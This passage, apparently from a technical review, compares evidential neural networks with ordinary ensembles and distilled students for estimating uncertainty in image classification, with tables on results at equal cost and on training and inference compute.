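| Total uncertainty | 0.816 | 1.099 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mutual information within members | 0.028 | 0.265 |
| Disagreement between members | 0.525 | 0 |

When two evidential networks in an ensemble confidently predict different classes, each has almost no epistemic uncertainty on its own, and only their disagreement reveals the problem. When both output no evidence, their predictions agree, so the uncertainty estimate from an ordinary ensemble would indicate a noisy image. The mutual information within each Dirichlet indicates a lack of knowledge instead.

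The best test of the evidential loss, which none of these studies ran, would therefore compare M evidential networks with M ordinary ones. Both ensembles would need almost the same compute for training and inference, because the networks differ only in their loss and final layer. If the evidential ensemble did no better, the Dirichlet outputs would add nothing useful beyond the disagreement among ordinary networks. They may not add much on familiar images, where λ largely determines the width of each Dirichlet, but they could still help on unfamiliar ones.

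An evidential ensemble gives up the method's main attraction, which is that it needs only one pass. If a system can run only one pass, the ensemble comparison would show whether the loss is useful in principle, but not which network to use.

### Results at equal cost

The table shows which costs the studies held equal and how the evidential networks did.

| Rival | Costs held equal | Results for evidential networks |
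|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | Training and inference, apart from tuning | Better at separating correct from wrong predictions on ImageNet when tuned; worse at abstaining in both ImageNet benchmarks; conflicting results on unfamiliar images |
| One student distilled from an ensemble | Inference only | About equal at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10; worse on CIFAR-100 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | Neither | Better at separating correct from wrong predictions on ImageNet when tuned; worse at abstaining and at detecting unfamiliar images |
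| Ordinary ensemble against an evidential ensemble of the same size | Both | None of these studies measured this |
| Ordinary ensemble against one larger evidential network with the same total compute | Total cost | None of these studies measured this |

Two methods are exceptions on CIFAR-10, and both used more than ordinary labels. Pseudo-counts informed by a density model matched an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, and the 2019 Prior Networks, which also trained on outliers, beat an ensemble at the same task.

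How much training compute matters depends on how many images a system will classify. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Shen and colleagues, each network trained on 40,000 images for up to 100 epochs. If training on an image takes about as much compute as three ordinary passes, a full 100-epoch run takes the equivalent of 12 million passes. The table gives the approximate total compute for training and then using each system, in millions of passes.

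| System | 100,000 images classified | 1 billion images classified |
|---|---|---|
| One evidential network | 12 | 1,012 |
| Student distilled from 100 networks | 1,212 | 2,212 |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 1,210 | 101,200 |

For a small project, the distilled student takes about 100 times as much total compute as the evidential network, and almost exactly as much as the ensemble it copies. At a billion images, the student takes only about twice as much as the evidential network, while the ensemble takes 100 times as much. Comparisons at equal inference compute are therefore most relevant to large deployments, where distillation is a serious rival. For small projects, total compute matters more, and the results for a single ordinary network are the most useful guide.
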